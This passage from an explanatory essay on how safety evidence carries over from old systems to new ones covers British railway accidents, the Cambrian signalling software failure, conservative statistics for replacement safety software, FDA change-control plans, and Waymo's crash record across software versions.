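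- Interlocking physically connects the levers that work signals and points, the movable rails at a junction. A signaller cannot clear a signal unless the points are set correctly and no conflicting signal is clear.
- An automatic continuous brake works on every carriage, and air pressure or a vacuum holds it *off*. If the train comes apart, the pressure or vacuum is lost and the brakes go on.

At Armagh, block signalling would have kept the second train away from the hill and automatic brakes would have held the detached carriages, but interlocking would have made no difference. For years, the inspectors had recommended all three after other accidents, and the Armagh accident finally led Parliament to make them compulsory.

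Most of the large companies already had much of this equipment, and the others were still fitting it well into the 1890s. In 1901, for the first time, no passenger in the United Kingdom died in a train accident. The act was probably only partly responsible, because many companies would have fitted the equipment anyway. Safety also still depended on attentive signallers. At Quintinshill in Scotland in 1915, signallers forgot a train standing outside their signal box and cleared the line for another, and more than 200 people died.

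Railways later replaced mechanical levers with electrical relays and then computers, but they kept the principle of interlocking. The lesson still applied because it was about what the equipment had to prevent, and engineers could meet that requirement with whatever technology they had.

### Southall, Ladbroke Grove and the red signal

Neither block signalling nor interlocking can stop a driver from passing a red signal. From the 1950s British Railways fitted a system that sounds a warning in the cab as a train approaches a signal at caution or danger. The brakes go on unless the driver presses a button, but a driver who presses it, perhaps out of habit, can carry on towards a red signal.

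The table groups Evans's accidents to separate collisions in which a driver passed a red signal and entered another train's path. The rates are per billion train-kilometres.

| Period | Collisions after a train passed a red signal into another's path | Rate | All other fatal accidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1976 | 4 | 0.9 | 35 | 7.9 |
| 1977–1986 | 4 | 1.0 | 17 | 4.1 |
| 1987–1996 | 5 | 1.2 | 11 | 2.6 |
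| 1997–2001 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2002–2019 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

These collisions became only slightly less frequent over 35 years, while other fatal accidents fell by about 95%. The equipment changed little and everyone understood the danger, but the collisions continued because the equipment still allowed them.

A remedy, automatic train protection (ATP), was already available. It continuously calculates the highest safe speed and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. In 1989 the inquiry into a collision at Clapham Junction recommended ATP for the whole network, although faulty wiring had caused that collision and Evans classes it as one that ATP would not have prevented. British Rail tried ATP on two routes, but the government decided that fitting it everywhere would cost too much for the lives it would save.

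On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The high-speed train's cab warning system was out of order, and its automatic train protection (ATP), which few trains had, was switched off. On 5 October 1999 a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles away, and hit an express almost head-on at a combined speed of 209 kilometres per hour, killing 31 people. Drivers had already passed that signal at red eight times in about six years, so the railway had plenty of earlier incidents to learn from.

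By then the government had chosen a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). When a signal is red, transmitters between the rails beside it trigger the brakes of any train that passes over them. Many signals have another pair further back, a short distance apart. Equipment on the train times the journey between the two and brakes the train before the signal if it is going too fast. TPWS aims to stop a train before the place where it could hit another, though not always at the signal itself, and a very fast train may still go too far.

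Ministers signed the regulations in August 1999, after Southall but two months before Ladbroke Grove, and set a deadline of the end of 2003. The industry met the deadline, partly because it could add TPWS to existing signals and trains. Fitting took just over four years, but it finished 14 years after the Clapham inquiry recommended ATP. During those 14 years, five more collisions of the kind shown in the table killed 48 people. Even a prompt start on ATP would have come too late to prevent some of those collisions.

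Evans's records show no fatal collision of this kind from 2002 to 2019. The earlier rate would have produced about ten, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Better driver training and changes at the worst signals must have helped too, and TPWS coverage was incomplete until the end of 2003. In Evans's model, the expected deaths from train accidents in 2003 were 4.1 a year without TPWS and 2.5 with it.

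The evidence from Europe is less clear. ETSC reports that the share of accidents caused by trains passing red signals fell from 40% in the 1990s to 21% in the 2010s, and that Evans attributes this to train protection. If the overall accident rate fell by 6% a year, the rate of red-signal accidents fell by about 84% between the two decades, and the rate of other accidents by about 60%. But PACTS, a British transport safety council, summarised an earlier version of the work and described the mix of causes as unchanged over the long term. The 2021 comparison of the two decades is more specific, but its finding still warrants some caution.

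### How long-lived equipment helps and delays learning

Long-lived equipment gives investigators time to notice a pattern. A signal that stands in the same place for twenty years can build up its own record of incidents, as the one at Ladbroke Grove did. Corrections also stay useful for longer. Once engineers add TPWS to a signal, it protects every train with the matching equipment for as long as the signal is in use.

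But a railway can take decades to retire equipment that it knows to be weak. British Rail introduced its Mark 1 carriages in 1951, and inspectors later worried about how badly they crumpled in collisions. Mark 1 or older carriages were involved in 42 of the 61 fatal accidents to passenger trains on Evans's list, most recently in 1994. The 1999 regulations also required railways to modify or withdraw the Mark 1s, and nearly all had gone by the end of 2005. Evans found an average of 5.0 deaths per accident in the older trains and 4.3 in newer ones, but the difference could be chance.

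Train protection is especially slow to arrive because it works only where both the track and the train are equipped. Britain intends to replace TPWS eventually with the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises speed continuously, but RSSB's *Train operations* says the older controls must remain effective until ETCS is widely used. Railways can also lose protection they already have. ORR, the rail regulator, has drawn attention to operators that switch off speed supervision on existing trains or bring in replacement trains without compatible equipment.

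### Judging a new system by an old one

European law has a formal way to apply an old record to a new railway system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) defines a *reference system* as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level", against which engineers can judge another system's risks. The European Commission (2013) sets four conditions:

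- The reference system must already have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must still qualify for approval in the country introducing the change.
- Its functions and its connections to other systems must be similar to those of the new system.
- Railways must use it under similar operating conditions.
- The surrounding environment must also be similar.

The comparison is made separately for each hazard, so an old braking system could help show that a new train's brakes are safe, but not its doors. Where the systems match, the organisation proposing the change can treat the risk as acceptable. Where they differ, it must show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference system, an accepted code of practice or a separate risk estimate. If it cannot, it must add safety measures. An independent assessor checks the work.

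This is more precise than asking whether two systems are broadly alike, and it would have been a good question to ask Boeing about the 737 MAX. But the conditions do not specify how many hours or failures would make a system proven in use (the next section covers statistical rules for software). A company that relies on a reference system may also limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and listing the differences. It could then miss a danger in a part it wrongly believes to be the same.

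The organisation making the change also decides whether it is significant enough to need the full process. One criterion is novelty, which covers what is new to that organisation as well as to the industry, so a proven foreign system can count as novel for a railway that has never run one. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *CSM Review vision document*, explain that the EU's rail agency asked in February 2025 for a mandate to review this method and several related ones.

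### The Cambrian line in 2017

In 2011 Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway tracks, finished installing computer-based signalling on the Cambrian lines in Wales as a trial for the rest of the network. A control centre radios each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which the driver sees on a screen. Seven places on the coast had temporary speed limits because people using level crossings could not otherwise see a train in time to get out of its way.

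Late on 19 October 2017 the computer that sends these messages restarted after a conflict between two trains' permissions, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory, and a separate server was supposed to send them again. This time the server sent nothing, but the signallers' screen showed all seven limits in place. The next morning three trains ran without the limits, and none of their drivers reported anything. The fourth train travelled at about 80 km/h through a section limited to 30 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault. Nobody was hurt.

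RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces the failure to the design. The specification called for less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the same figure as in aviation. The server met a lower standard, so its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on signallers to compare the speed limits on the screen with a printed list after each restart. That check was useful only if the screen and the limits could not fail together, but one part of the server's program both sent the limits and updated the screen. When that part stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, the screen kept showing the limits from before the restart. The valve light at Three Mile Island was similarly misleading.

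Ansaldo had based much of its safety case on a related system still under development for a new high-speed line in eastern France. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, raised its most serious category of comment because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version. It dropped the objection after Ansaldo supplied a review by the French railway SNCF. Engineers on the French project later moved the temporary limits into memory that survives a restart. They did this because French signallers had no terminal on which to check the limits, but the change also removed the danger, which the engineers had not known about. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, but it thought the signallers' check was enough.

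The Cambrian approval came before the 2013 regulation. The French system would not have met the regulation's conditions, because it was not yet in use and track workers rather than signallers entered the speed limits. The reviewers relied on the French design but did not follow what happened to it afterwards.

Some old lessons still applied to the new equipment. When the main computer in the Cambrian system's computerised interlocking restarted, the system withheld permission for trains to move, just as an automatic brake stops a train that splits. Engineers also already knew that two safeguards needed to be independent, and European standards required designers to look for single failures that could defeat both. False "all clear" signals had happened before too. At Clapham, a wiring fault had shown drivers a proceed signal while a train was standing ahead.

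The new failure was that one software fault removed all seven temporary speed limits on the line when a computer restarted, and hid the loss from the people responsible for checking for it. On a conventional line, signs mark each limit and magnets between the rails trigger a warning in the cab. A sign can fall down, but a computer restart cannot remove them all. Drivers on both kinds of line must also read about the limits in a weekly notice, but RAIB warned that drivers may rely on the screen in the cab over what they remember from the notice.

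The new technology was also harder to learn from. Staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while getting trains running again, so investigators could not confirm that the database had been corrupt. Little of the original design record survived either, so Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo's business, had to build a replica and work backwards from the software. Britain's standard form for reporting signalling failures, introduced in 2008, left the categories for this type of signalling blank because nobody had enough experience to fill them in, and they were still blank in the 2016 replacement. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said that dangerous failures in digital systems tend to come from their design rather than from breakdowns, and that it can be hard to know how ready-made components will behave together.

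After the incident, staff at first re-entered the limits by hand after each restart and sent out a test train. Later, they did a second restart and had the data independently checked instead. A software update in March 2019 removed the cause of that kind of restart. RAIB had also recommended that Network Rail learn more from software failures and that Hitachi remove the need for signallers to check the reloaded limits. The regulator did not close those two recommendations until March 2024, according to Stewart's (2024) letter in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*.

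Seven months later, two passenger trains collided head-on at Talerddig, on another part of the Cambrian lines. RAIB (2026) reports that one of them should have stopped in a passing loop but continued into the single-track section. One passenger died and four people were seriously injured. ETCS controlled the trains there, but the rails were slippery, a danger railways had known about long before they had computers.

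## Replacing proven safety software with a new version

Suppose a nuclear plant wants to replace shutdown software that has worked every time the reactor needed it. Everyone involved expects the new version to be better, and the reactor, the instruments and the software's job will stay the same. Engineers judge such software by its probability of failure on demand. How much should the old version's record count in favour of the new one?

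Regulators face similar claims. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls an American company and its partner arguing that their software was fit for new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl, in a group working for the NRC, had to find grounds in the literature for accepting or rejecting the argument.

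Decades of use can provide little evidence about a shutdown system, because a reactor seldom needs one. If the system has handled 100 demands without failing, we can conclude by the rule of three only that it probably fails on fewer than 3% of demands. That isn't nearly good enough. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that will face 100 demands in its lifetime. For a 99% chance of handling them all, its probability of failure on demand has to be about 0.0001. Showing this by the rule of three would take 30,000 demands without a failure, most of them simulated. Operators who have collected that much evidence about one version will want to reuse it for the next.

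### What the standards accept

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows past use as evidence only when the system and its conditions of use are identical, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). By that rule, none of the old version's record counts towards the new one.

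The rule has a statistical basis. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain that a program always does the same thing with the same inputs, but its failures can still look random because the inputs vary. An assessor can then treat the failures as events that arrive at a steady average rate, as long as faults rarely cause failures and neither the program nor the pattern of inputs changes. The records must also cover every failure and all the hours of use. If engineers fix a bug, they usually have to treat the result as a different component, even though the fix has presumably improved it.

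For the two highest of its four safety levels, the 2003 edition of the European railway signalling standard EN 50129 recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment. It also recommended a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. A million hours without a dangerous failure supports a rate of no more than three per million hours, but the highest level in IEC 61508, for systems that work continuously, requires less than one per 100 million hours. The recommended experience falls short of that by a factor of 300, so it can only support a case that rests mainly on other evidence.

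Salako and colleagues think the demand for identical systems is too strict. A small change can ruin a program's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record has lost only some of its relevance, though it is hard to say how much. The IEC, which publishes the standard, is rewriting its guidance on proof from past use, and voting on the new text is due to close in November 2026. The revised part on software also adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

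### Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

The case for being strict about the conditions of use is stronger. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed on 4 June 1996 because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5's designers had reused the whole unit that tracks the rocket's position and movement and, according to Schäbe and Braband, had tested it less because of its good record.

The software converted some measurements into a format that could hold only a limited range of numbers. To save computing time, its programmers had protected four values against a failed conversion and left three unprotected, because they thought those three could never get too large. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, and one of the unprotected values went out of range. The main computer and its backup were running the same program, so both crashed and sent out diagnostic data that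 the autopilot treated as real positions and speeds.

A longer record on Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem. That rocket had flown 116 missions by 2003, many of them after the Ariane 5 failure, and Schäbe and Braband assume that the unit worked on all of them. Even 116 successes would not have ruled out a failure rate of one in 39. More importantly, all the missions followed an Ariane 4 flight path. The engineers needed to know whether three values would stay within their old limits on Ariane 5, and they could have found out by simulating its flight.

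Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband's rough assumptions imply about 50,000 treatments before the first of these. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault, which had been in the software from the start, became more dangerous as they gained experience.

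### What it is worth to be "no worse"

At the reactor, only the software changes. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor can claim in that case. Let *q* be the old version's probability of failure on demand, which for now we treat as known, and let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. If the new version is no worse, it fails with a probability of at most *q*. If it is worse, nothing the assessor has said limits how much worse, so the cautious assumption is that it fails every time. The expected probability of failure is therefore at most

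$$cq + (1-c)\times 1 = 1 - c(1-q)$$

For *q* = 0.0001 and *c* = 0.99, this comes to about 0.0101, a hundred times the old version's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, and the figure would still be 0.01 even if the old version could never fail. With *c* = 0.9999, it is about 0.0002.

This is a worst case before anyone has tested the new version. A program that fails every time will fail its first test, so testing quickly rules out the highest failure rates. The table applies Littlewood and colleagues' formula to our reactor, assuming the tests are independent and typical of real demands.

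| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Worst-case expected probability of failure, before testing | After 10 passed tests | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.0029 | 0.00038 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.0038 | 0.00049 | 0.00014 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.00045 | 0.00014 | 0.00010 |
| 99.99% | 0.00020 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |

The table can be used to estimate roughly how many tests the old record is worth. An assessor who ignores the old version and starts by treating every probability of failure as equally likely would expect a probability of about 0.0098 after 100 passed tests. Getting down to 0.00014 would take about 7,200 more passed tests. The old record is therefore worth about 7,200 tests to someone who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, but only about 250 to someone who is 50% sure.

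Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on their confidence that a new version was at least as safe as the old one. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious figure, because programmers who try to improve a program succeed more often than they make it worse. A higher figure needs evidence about how often similar changes have gone wrong. Testing a new component against its specification may not be enough. If the specification is wrong, the component could meet it more reliably than the old one did and still make the whole system less safe.

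Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same reasoning to any new safety-critical system. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a new aircraft type has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, and certain that the chance is no worse than one in 1,000. The expected chance on an early flight could be as high as one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Claiming an even lower chance of failure would hardly change this, because the risk comes almost entirely from the possibility that the claim is wrong. They cite the badly wrong safety assessments of the 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

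In this model, the worst-case figure in the table never falls below 0.0001, however many tests the new version passes. The assessor has claimed only that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a cautious reading is that the two are equally good.

To go lower, the assessor has to allow that the old version may have been better than its record could prove. It might even have been perfect, meaning it would never have failed however long it ran. Zhao and colleagues argue that perfection can be easier to believe in than a tiny probability of failure, because a program can be simple enough for its designers to have got it right. If the old version may be perfect and the new one is probably no worse, then the new one may be perfect too, and each test it passes makes that more likely.

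In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's probability of failure is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. After 10,000 passed tests, the new version's worst-case expected probability of failure is still 0.001. If the assessor also gives the old version a 50% chance of being perfect, that figure falls to 0.000037.

### Why the old version's odds are too optimistic

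In practice nobody knows the old version's probability of failure exactly, so an assessor has a range of possible values, some more likely than others. Littlewood and colleagues show that the seemingly cautious approach of assuming the same range for the new version, and updating it as test results come in, can overrate the new version even if it is certainly no worse than the old one.

In a simplified example, the old version's probability of failure is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. The new version halves this probability in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second, giving 0.05 or 0.001.

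| | Using the old version's values | Using the new version's true values |
|---|---|---|
| Bad case | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Good case | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected probability of failure before testing | 0.0505 | 0.0255 |
| Chance of passing 50 tests in the bad case | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Expected probability of failure after passing 50 tests | 0.0015 | 0.0047 |

Before testing, the old values are the cautious choice. But a program that fails one time in ten almost never passes all 50 tests, so an assessor using the old values concludes that the bad case is practically impossible. A program that fails one time in 20 passes them all more often, so after 50 passed tests there is still about a 7% chance that the new version is the bad one. The new version's expected probability of failure is then three times what the assessor calculates. In this example, the old values are too optimistic from the 17th passed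 test onwards.

The new version is better, but the improvement removed failures that testing would have caught easily and left rarer ones that are harder to find. The same number of tests without a failure is therefore less reassuring than it would have been for the old version.

The effect also occurs when the probability of failure can take more than two values. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old version's probability of failure can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.001. The assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, and it passes 100,000 tests. The new version's expected probability of failure is then 0.000026 in the worst case, compared with about 0.000009 if the assessor had started from the old version's distribution.

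These calculations use a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires assessors to start with a probability for every possible failure rate, which few could justify. In the conservative version, they state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.001". The method then uses the set of starting probabilities that gives the worst result among all those consistent with these beliefs.

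### What evidence of improvement can add

Salako and colleagues go through several reasons for thinking that a new version is no worse than the old one, and some are much stronger than others. If a team writes the new version to the same specification with better methods, the evidence is about what those methods usually achieve. The new program could still, by chance, be unusually bad, or the old one unusually good. Fixing known faults gives evidence more specific to the program, but some fixes introduce new faults.

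Adding an independent safety monitor to the old system gives a stronger argument for safety than replacing the old system. If the monitor can shut the reactor down by itself, the combined system fails only when both parts fail, so it can fail only when the old system would have failed alone. Some doubt remains, because adding safety equipment has occasionally made a system less safe.

The same reasoning applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. An engineer can test a system on more of the demands that tend to cause failures, so that real use should be easier. A company can move a product with a good record to a place where it will receive fewer difficult inputs. Ariane 5's designers in effect made this second argument when they reused software from Ariane 4, but the new rocket gave the software more difficult inputs than the old one had.

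Salako and colleagues use the example of a reactor's protection software. The old version has handled 100 demands without failing. The assessor wants to know whether the new version's probability of failure is at most 0.0001, and already has some confidence that each version meets a stricter design goal of 0.000001. The table below applies their formula, assuming 70% confidence in that goal and 10,000 passed tests of the new version. The second row adds a case with a much longer record.

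| Old version's record without failure | Minimum confidence in the new version if the assessor is 80% sure that it is no worse | If the assessor is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demands | 82% | 86% |
| 30,000 demands | 86% | 99% |

An assessor who knew nothing about the old version would get 86% from the new version's tests alone. The old record therefore helps substantially only when it is long and the assessor also has strong evidence that the new version is no worse. For replacement shutdown software, the assessor may well have that evidence, but a lifetime of 100 demands is too short a record unless engineers have also tested the old version extensively.

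Taking the old version into account can reduce confidence from 86% to 82%. This is because the method considers every relationship between the two versions that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, including the possibility that the new version is good mainly if the old one was bad. In that case, the old version's successes count against the new one. For a similar reason, an extremely long record for the old version eventually starts to reduce confidence in the new one.

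Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this. They reply that an absurd worst case often means the assessor knows something relevant and hasn't stated it. That defence is reasonable, but it gives the assessor a lot of freedom, since they can turn the same evidence into a formal belief in several ways, some of which give much better results than others. Salako and colleagues warn that it would be "unethical and dangerous" to choose one because it produces the answer someone wants.

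### After the new version fails a test

All these calculations assume that the new version passes every test. If it fails one and the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix made no difference than to start counting again from zero, which is the obvious response. Littlewood and David Wright showed this in a 1997 paper, which Salako and Muhammad (2025) build on in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

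Suppose the software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely would need 4,602 tests without a failure. If the software failed on its 1,000th test and the count began again, testing could end after a total of 5,602 tests. The more cautious rule would require 9,229, or 13,855 after a second failure.

Salako and Muhammad then calculate the worst case for an assessor who can defend only part of those starting beliefs. The assessor needs about 39,000 to 47,000 tests without a failure, depending on which part, and about 52,000 to 63,000 with one failure. For some starting beliefs, no number of passed tests is enough after a single failure.

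If the aim is caution, it is consistent to treat a repaired program as a different component and still count its predecessor's failure. The old version's successes may not apply to the new one, because the fix could have broken something. The old version's failure still counts because it is also evidence about the people and methods that produced the software, and those are usually the same after the fix.

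### American rules on changed medical devices

The United States approves many new medical devices through a process known as 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, but it can use different technology if it is as safe and effective as the old device and doesn't raise different questions of safety. French railway law similarly requires changes to a whole system to leave it at least as safe overall as before.

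Littlewood and colleagues mention both rules as everyday versions of the claim that a new system is no worse than an old one, and say that nobody had formally worked out the consequences of such claims. One consequence is that doubt accumulates over successive comparisons. A device cleared through 510(k) can serve as the comparison for the next one, and so on. If each comparison has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of ten is wrong is nearly 10%. A manufacturer could avoid most of this added doubt by comparing the latest device directly with the first, but the two might by then have little in common.

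The problem arises more often with software that learns from data, because its developers may want to retrain it many times a year. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

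Agreeing on the tests in advance makes it harder for a company to see the results and then choose a comparison that favors the new version. The company also has to specify which aspects of the old version's performance the new one must preserve. But retraining can make a model worse at something nobody thought to include, and the agreed tests would not detect that.

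## Driverless cars whose software keeps changing

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a large public crash record and keeps updating its software. The software relies on machine learning, but its task of driving passengers through traffic is fairly fixed. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026.

### How many miles would be enough

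American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. The rule of three gives the answer:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Driverless cars would have to drive about 274 million miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do that, and any deaths would lengthen the test. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, far enough for about 96 deaths. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more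 common, so 3.9 million miles without one would support the equivalent claim about reported injuries.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a hundred cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In an online discussion in 2025, the software engineering writer Derek Jones called that calculation "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use, not whether cars already in mass use have been safe. He accepted that their calculation wrongly assumes the car doesn't change. He still finds it useful, because a safety claim that fails under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic for real ones.

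Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but only if every version of its software counts as the same system. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. If each release had to start again from zero, it would need 69 weeks at 4 million miles a week to reach 275 million, so the company would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months. If Waymo released a new version every month, each would drive only about 17 million miles, and none could qualify, however safe it was. A month without a death would show only that the release caused fewer than about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

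### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's published comparison covers the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are derived from its percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human figure as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
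| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a useful comparison. It takes the severity of serious crashes from police reports, and marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. The count in the first row could therefore be too low, although six crashes instead of three would still be 90% fewer than expected.

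The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but they are counted regardless of fault and include cases in which someone drove into the back of a Waymo.

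Waymo calculates human crash rates from police-reported crashes and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

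Some of the remaining objections are minor. A robotaxi travelling empty has no occupants to injure, but the reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being inside, is as large as the reduction in injuries. Human drivers also have older cars on average, but this seems to make little difference. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

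The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is smaller, covering 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo uses the same peer-reviewed methods for its newer figures, but reviewers have not checked the latest results.

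The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, 68% fewer than for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 59% to 75%. The institute has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Safety Research Partners".

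The two analyses differ most in Austin, where IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, but IIHS had relatively little data from Austin. They also differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The analyses count different kinds of crash over different periods, but the choice of human benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's reported advantage is larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix mostly because the human injury rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the rate it uses for Phoenix, while its own injury rate is only slightly higher in San Francisco.

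IIHS mainly criticizes the federal data. Companies have to report crashes but not how far their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS's president said the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

### Adding up different versions

Most of Waymo's published results combine all its driverless miles, regardless of software version or vehicle generation. Waymo argues that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part for firm conclusions, and that researchers commonly group different manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. It also says that recent miles count for more because there are more of them. The mileage figures support this last point. NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says Waymo's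 system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so more than 60% of the present total comes from the year or so before the end of June 2026.

Pooling data across software versions is a reasonable way to judge whether the service as a whole has been safer than human drivers. It is much less useful for judging the software on the road today. Waymo's cars drive about 17 million miles a month and, at their usual rate, have about 12 injury crashes in that time. If a bad release doubled that rate for a month, the pooled result would change only from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 81% fewer.

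Anyone looking at that month alone would probably notice the increase, because 23 crashes instead of 12 would be unlikely to happen by chance. A month would also be long enough to confirm that a release was safer than human drivers, who would have about 65 injury crashes over the same distance. Restarting the count with every release therefore makes it practically impossible to support claims about deaths, but claims about injuries can still be supported fairly well. Serious injuries fall in between. Human drivers would have three or four serious-injury crashes in 17 million miles, so a month without any would be just enough to show an improvement.

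Waymo's published totals give a rough check on whether pooling miles from different software versions hides large changes. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark after about 170 million miles, and the same reduction after 271 million. Unless the benchmark changed, the reduction over the last 100 million miles must also have been about 82%, even though the software had changed. An average over that many miles could still hide a few bad weeks, and it includes only failures that end in a crash.

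Waymo says it judges new releases separately, before they carry passengers. It tests each candidate against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the way the company operates it. Waymo's public description does not give the pass marks or the results.

### From a crash to a software update

A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The regulator, NHTSA, says Waymo told it about the crash the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation.

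The car's sensors record what happened, so engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and test revised software in it. They can also vary the scene, for example by making a pedestrian step out sooner. The replay becomes less reliable once the new software acts differently from the old, because the people in the recording cannot react to the change unless the engineers also simulate their behaviour. Regression tests then run the new version through earlier scenes, after which the company sends the update to every car wirelessly.

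Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, that its cars weren't in, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are Waymo's own results, and they depend on how well the simulator imitates traffic.

The whole process can take months. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, then moved forward and hit another car. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the company's filings on the car-news site AutoSpies, says the update began to reach cars in mid-September, after the fleet had driven for four months without it, and reached the last of them in early November.

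### The school bus recall

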